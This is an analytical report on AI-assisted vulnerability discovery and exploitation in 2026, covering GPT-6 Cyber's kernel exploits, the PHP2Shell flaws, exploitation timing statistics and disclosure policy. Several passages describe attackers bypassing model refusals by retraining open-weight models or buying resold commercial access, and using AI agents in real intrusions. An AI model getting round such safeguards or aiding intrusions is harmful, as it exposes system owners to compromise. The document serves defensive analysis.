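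Time matters less for a flaw that nobody else knows about than for one with a published patch, which an attacker has to exploit before people install the patch. Even so, a small group that can search the exposed parts of a 40-million-line codebase in 12 hours could check each new kernel version as it comes out, which would previously have been far too much code for a few people to read.

The agents still fail often. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a specified vulnerability, GPT-6 Cyber succeeded 48.5% of the time and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, 32.1%. These failures matter less to an attacker who can use any vulnerability that gives root access, because they can try another when one attempt fails. If ExploitGym is a fair guide, an attacker using GPT-6 Cyber on a target with only one known vulnerability has about an even chance of success.

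An exploit that works on a test machine may fail on a real one with different software or settings. A failed kernel exploit can crash the machine, which may alert its owner. OpenAI's researchers used a standard Linux distribution, so their exploits are probably more portable than ones built for a specially weakened target.

### Getting access to a capable model

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber's cybersecurity abilities as Critical, up from High for its predecessor. The company initially offered the model only to selected members of Daybreak Red, its programme for approved security customers. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the model was trained to stay within the limits researchers set.

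In the earlier generation, such restrictions greatly changed what a customer got. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* compares two models on a set of advanced security requests, such as developing exploits that combine several flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them and the restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber with 95%. These percentages don't measure how often an attack would have worked. Sol exploited 166 kernel flaws in OpenAI's own July run, so its refusals, more than any lack of ability, prevent an ordinary customer from getting a kernel exploit from it.

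Refusals offer no such protection if an attacker has a capable model whose weights are public, because nobody can revoke access to it and people can retrain it to comply. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* acknowledges that attackers can already use such open-weight models to run long operations. These models are less capable than GPT-6 Cyber, so this premise is the weakest of the five for kernel exploits today. That may soon change, since the Linux results went from 166 flaws to 948 in three months.

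O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts the restriction as a practical response. But as with Project Glasswing, O’Shei expects large companies to gain more from the head start than independent open-source maintainers do.

### A local exploit is only part of an attack

None of the 948 exploits would let a stranger break into a computer over the internet. The attacker first needs an account on the machine or another flaw that lets them run a program there. They also have to find victims with the right kernel version, avoid detection, and do something profitable with the access. On the photo-sharing website, a kernel exploit would be useless until the attacker got in another way, perhaps through the caption flaw.

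Once an attacker has some access to a machine, a kernel exploit could be worth a lot. The caption flaw might give the attacker control of only the program that reads pictures, and a kernel exploit could extend that control to the rest of the machine. On a university server with thousands of student accounts, one stolen password would provide the initial access. A cheap kernel exploit therefore makes many small break-ins more valuable, even though it does nothing by itself.

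Agents can also do some of the remaining work. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), published by the investment firm a16z, cites a campaign in August in which one operator used hundreds of agents and a cheap open-weight model to compromise 395 organisations. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier, got the list of targets from an internet scanning service, and went from an empty workspace to the first break-in in less than four hours. The flaws were in a print-management server that attackers could reach over the internet. The case therefore shows that finding and reaching targets can take little work when the vulnerable system is exposed, but not that agents could get a kernel exploit onto a well-guarded machine.

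### Defenders' savings

Cheaper discovery also helps people who repair software. OpenAI's $1.2 million paid for 948 proposed patches as well as the exploits. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classified as high severity, and Mozilla began fixing them soon after receiving the reports. OpenAI argues that defenders have structural advantages because they can give agents direct access to their own code and can get the strongest models before attackers do.

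The first advantage applies to a company's private software but not to Linux, whose code anyone can read. The second lasts only as long as both the restrictions and the lead over open-weight models do.

Defenders also save less on the rest of their work. OpenAI needed more than 250 people for a recent effort to find and fix flaws in its own systems, even though it had the newest model. After ten days, 61 kernel fixes had been merged, equal to 6% of the 948 flaws. Users then have to install each fix, and an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw on one useful machine.

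According to The Hacker News, the hope behind this kind of work is that defenders will fix so many flaws that attacking the software becomes "cost prohibitive". OpenAI could test this by running GPT-6 Cyber again, with the same instructions, once the fixes are in, and comparing the cost per exploit. If the next root exploit still costs about $1,280, the patches will have removed only a small share of the exploitable flaws. The comparison between July and October can't test this because the model improved while developers were patching the kernel.

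## Between patch and attack: the PHP flaws of October 2026

A week after OpenAI's agents wrote their kernel exploits in a laboratory, the makers of PHP fixed two critical flaws that could let a stranger run programs on a web server over the internet. News reports called the pair PHP2Shell. PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites whose language is known, including those built with WordPress. AI-assisted audits had shown how dangerous the flaws were, and many people expected attackers to break into huge numbers of websites within hours.

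### A stalled repair and a leak

A PHP developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024, while fixing a different fault that an outside audit had found. At the time, nobody knew how an attacker could use the flaw. Every fix the security team considered had drawbacks, such as breaking other software. The team needed consensus to choose one and could not reach it, so the work stalled for months. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that pays developers to work on PHP, calls the delay "a structural failure" in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

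On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a working attack that exploited the root cause of the 2024 problem. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and the security firm Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August. For this flaw, the AI-assisted researchers' main contribution was to show that a known fault was exploitable.

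Three reports in two weeks also suggest that rediscovery is now much more common than the 2017 studies found. The first two reports may not have been fully independent, since Calif was working within OpenAI's programme. But if three teams could find the attack in August, an attacker with similar tools might have found it too.

The Foundation made the repair its top priority and arranged for the largest web hosts to receive it before the public did. On 20 October, at about 15:00 UTC, the two CVE identifiers began circulating online. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a pseudonymous user of the forum Hacker News had leaked some information about the flaws.

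*Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) quotes that day's public notice, in which PHP gave both flaws a severity of 9.2 and promised fixes at 14:00 UTC the next day. The Foundation's account implies that the release was originally planned for 22 October, so the leak probably brought it forward by a day.

French public administrations and the University of Vienna took websites offline until they could install the fixes. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to theirs, according to Irei (2026) in *PHP2Shell postmortem*.

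PHP's developers released the fixes on 21 October. They said that only updating gave complete protection, according to *PHP Security Releases Fix Two Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Barnes, 2026). But they released updates only for version 8.2 and later, while the flaws go back to version 5.4, which is more than a decade old. Many routers and storage devices also contain PHP, and their owners have to wait for the manufacturer to release an update.

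### Millions of attempts and few break-ins

Matthew Prince, the head of the network company Cloudflare, said the company saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the release, tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and then millions.

Very few of these attempts seem to have worked. By about 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Around the same time, the security commentator Adrian Sanabria wrote that none of the public exploits appeared to work. Calif and the security firm Trail of Bits apparently had working exploits but kept them private.

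Break-ins came to light within days. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, describes a campaign that the security firm Dream uncovered. The attackers started with a list of about 19,000 internet-connected firewalls, narrowed it to 240 in four countries, and broke into 24. On 22 of those, they only left themselves a way back in. They concentrated on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

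*Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026) gives the total as 25 firewalls and management servers, and reports that the manufacturer has confirmed attacks on a small number of customers. The attackers also needed a flaw in the Linux kernel, because the PHP flaws did not give them full control. Local kernel exploits are valuable because they can be used in this way.

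Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, gives two reasons for the lack of mass attacks: the organisations that knew about the flaws mostly kept the details secret until the largest hosts had the fixes, and the flaws were hard to exploit. The second reason probably matters more, because attackers still had targets after the fixes were released. According to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, over 22.6 million systems exposed to the internet were still potentially affected more than a week after the release, but attackers had not compromised any WordPress sites. Some of those systems may have had protection that an outside scan could not detect.

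Irei asks whether the security industry overreacted. The operators who shut down their websites for a day may have prevented very little, because the public exploits did not work. But they could not have known that on 20 October, and the attackers who broke into the firewalls had a private exploit that did.

The repairs continued for at least another month. Another PHP flaw became public two days after the October release, and its fix was due on 19 November, nearly four weeks later (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). That day's updates fixed seven critical flaws, one of which resulted from an incomplete October fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Four days later, another flaw was reported that reopened the original line of attack (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*).

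### What attackers can learn from a patch

Attackers can find a fault by comparing the old and new versions of a program, and this is easier when little else has changed. In an ordinary release, a security fix may be hidden among hundreds of other changes, but an emergency release contains little besides the fix. PHP's code is also public, so attackers did not have to reverse-engineer a compiled program.

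An attacker who knows where a fault is must still work out how to exploit it. This is easy for the caption flaw in the invented image library, because the missing check shows what kind of file would cause trouble. The PHP flaws were hard to exploit, and the public exploits still did not work several days after the fixes came out, even though many skilled people had studied the changes. Silvanovich's rule of assuming no time between patch and exploit would therefore have been too pessimistic about most attackers here, though perhaps not about the ones who attacked the firewalls.

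Language models can help with both steps, and researchers' systems already write exploits for some known flaws for a few dollars each. In November 2026 Google reported finding an AI tool made to turn patches into exploits. Its existence shows that somebody thought the work worth automating, but not how often the tool succeeds or how many victims it has had.

Google recorded a sharp rise in attacks on known vulnerabilities in 2026. This fits the idea that attackers are learning more from patches, but published exploit code and better detection could also explain part of the increase.

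### Measuring the time to exploitation

Time to exploitation is the number of days between a vulnerability's publication and the first known attack on it. The result depends on what counts as an attack. For the PHP flaws, counting from the release on 21 October, it could be any of these:

| What counts as the first attack | Date in October 2026 | Days after the release |
|---|---|---|
| The first attempt on one of Amazon's decoys | 17 | −4 |
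| Attempts on the decoys by what looked like several attackers | 21 | 0 (about 12 hours before) |
| Most of the firewall break-ins | 23 to 24 | 2 to 3 |
| CISA's decision to add the flaws to its KEV catalog | week of 26 | at least 5 |

The attempt on 17 October came three days before the leak. Amazon's researchers do not know how the attacker learned of the flaw, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real system. Whittaker suggests somebody either stole the details or found the flaw independently. Either way, the attacker did not need the public patch. The firewall attackers may not have needed it either, since Dream believes they developed their exploit separately from the public ones.

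For vulnerabilities in general, VulnCheck's median time fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The median covers only vulnerabilities that attackers exploited.

A shorter observation period can also lower the median. Suppose that five flaws are published on 1 January, and attackers first use them after 20, 60, 100, 200 and 300 days. The median calculated at the end of the year is 100 days. By the end of June, only the first three attacks have happened, so the median calculated then is 60 days, even though the attackers are no faster. If VulnCheck grouped the vulnerabilities by publication date, this effect could explain some of the fall.

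Grouping the vulnerabilities by the date of the first attack would avoid that problem but create another, because the number of new vulnerabilities grew quickly in 2026. A larger share of those available to attackers were therefore recent, which would also lower the median. Attackers have probably become faster, but the fall from 120 days to 80 is not a reliable measure of how much.

The fall still matters to a company that patches slowly. A company that repairs 15% of its open vulnerabilities each month, in no particular order, will have repaired about 48% of them after 120 days but only about 35% after 80.

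### Attacks by people using AI

Dream found that the firewall attackers had installed Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and had used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. Dream attributes the campaign to a Chinese group, partly because of the attackers' language, their choice of models and their other tools. The choice of models is weak evidence of nationality, because people anywhere can use them. It is also unclear whether the attackers needed the models to write the exploit or only to sort through the list of targets.

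On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers had combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial models. Both methods get around the restrictions that Anthropic and OpenAI place on their strongest models.

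The agency judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This is more reassuring about the kind of attack than about the number. An organisation with an old, unpatched server may have escaped so far only because no attacker had time to try it, and agents make it much cheaper to try every organisation. The August campaign, for example, used hundreds of agents to compromise 395 organisations.

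Attackers also succeed with old flaws. The FBI, CISA and NSA's advisory of 8 October, *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), lists eight vulnerabilities used in a campaign to steal data from organisations around the world. Their identifiers date from 2014 to 2023.

### A steady share of a growing total

VulnCheck's estimate of the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has held steady at about 1.4%, but the CVE programme published about 48,000 records in 2025 and 109,348 in 2026 up to 5 December. If attackers exploited 1.4% in both years, the number of exploited vulnerabilities more than doubled, from about 670 to about 1,530.

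This calculation is valid only if the share is comparable between the two years. VulnCheck's count for 2025 came to only about 1%, and such counts grow as attackers exploit older vulnerabilities or someone discovers an earlier attack. The 2026 figure has had less time to grow, so the final number may be higher than 1,530. On the other hand, security firms may have watched more closely in 2026 and detected attacks they would have missed a year earlier.

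Google's data provide a useful check because its analysts count far fewer vulnerabilities as exploited. The number they recorded per month rose by about two thirds from 2025 to the first eight months of 2026, while the number of new CVE records per month rose by a little over three quarters, by Epoch AI's count. The exploited vulnerabilities Google recorded therefore also stayed at nearly the same share of new CVE records, roughly a quarter of one percent.

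The share of CVEs that attackers use has not fallen much so far. It would fall if AI tools were mainly adding trivial bugs to the CVE list, because the total would then grow much faster than the number that attackers use.

None of these figures measures harm. The PHP flaws add two to the count of exploited vulnerabilities, and the count would be the same if attackers had used them to take over a million websites.

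### Patching load, extra staff and outages

Defenders have to deal with all the new vulnerabilities, not just the 1.4%. A large company can hire people to cope with loads like Microsoft's record release, as Bank of America did, though the rush may have contributed to the November outages.

The PHP project had far less money. In May 2026 it gained a second security team, funded by a grant from the open-source security fund Alpha-Omega (PHP Foundation, 2026). Two more developers joined the Foundation in July and September to handle reports and make the code more resistant to attack. Between 1 July and the October release, PHP's security team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. If each CVE came from one report, at most 13% of the reports led to a CVE, similar to the share at curl. AI helps the team check and group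 reports, but people make all the decisions and work on every patch.

People who want faster patching point to cases like this one. Cloudflare saw attempts increase tenfold within 45 minutes of the release, and a company that waits for its monthly maintenance day cannot respond in time. The hosting company Falcon Internet (2026), which has run PHP servers for three decades, writes that the sites attackers break into usually differ from the rest in how long their owners take to install fixes. The old vulnerabilities in the October advisory support this view, since fixes for most of them have presumably existed for years.

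The case for selective patching is that any update might break a working system, and the other 98.6% of vulnerabilities have no known attack for an update to prevent. A team that installs everything at once also has less time to test each update. Sanabria advised companies to patch PHP on internet-facing websites first, and to treat devices as low risk if untrusted networks cannot reach them. The advice seems sensible, although the attackers in Dream's campaign targeted firewalls, which also face the internet but which few people think of as PHP servers.

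A company can reconcile the two positions by installing a few patches within hours and leaving the rest for a normal schedule, if it can tell which are urgent. A ranking such as EPSS helps, but it can score only vulnerabilities that have a published CVE record, so it could not have provided any warning of the attempt on 17 October. The warning about the PHP flaws came from the developers' own notice. CISA later gave federal agencies less than its usual two weeks to install the fixes.

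### Shorter disclosure periods

PHP's developers took 71 days to go from Calif's report to a release, with several people working full time and eventually through weekends. That was well within the 90 days that Project Zero and Anthropic allowed at the time, but it would have been too slow under their new policies. Project Zero's coming 60-day limit would have expired on 10 October, and Anthropic's 30-day limit for serious flaws would have expired on 10 September.

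The best argument for shorter deadlines in this case is that a release on 10 October would have come a week before the first known attempt to exploit the flaws. But even after 71 days, one fix was incomplete, and a 30-day deadline might have forced the developers to choose between a worse fix and none. A shorter deadline would have helped more in 2024, when work stalled because the developers knew of no way to exploit the fault. No outside finder was threatening to publish it then.

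OpenAI's proposal to warn selected organisations in stages resembles what PHP did with the large web hosts. The hosts had time to prepare, and the details mostly stayed secret, but the identifiers still leaked. Nobody has shown whether the leak came from one of the warned organisations. Everyone else learned from the leak that something was wrong less than a day before they could fix it.
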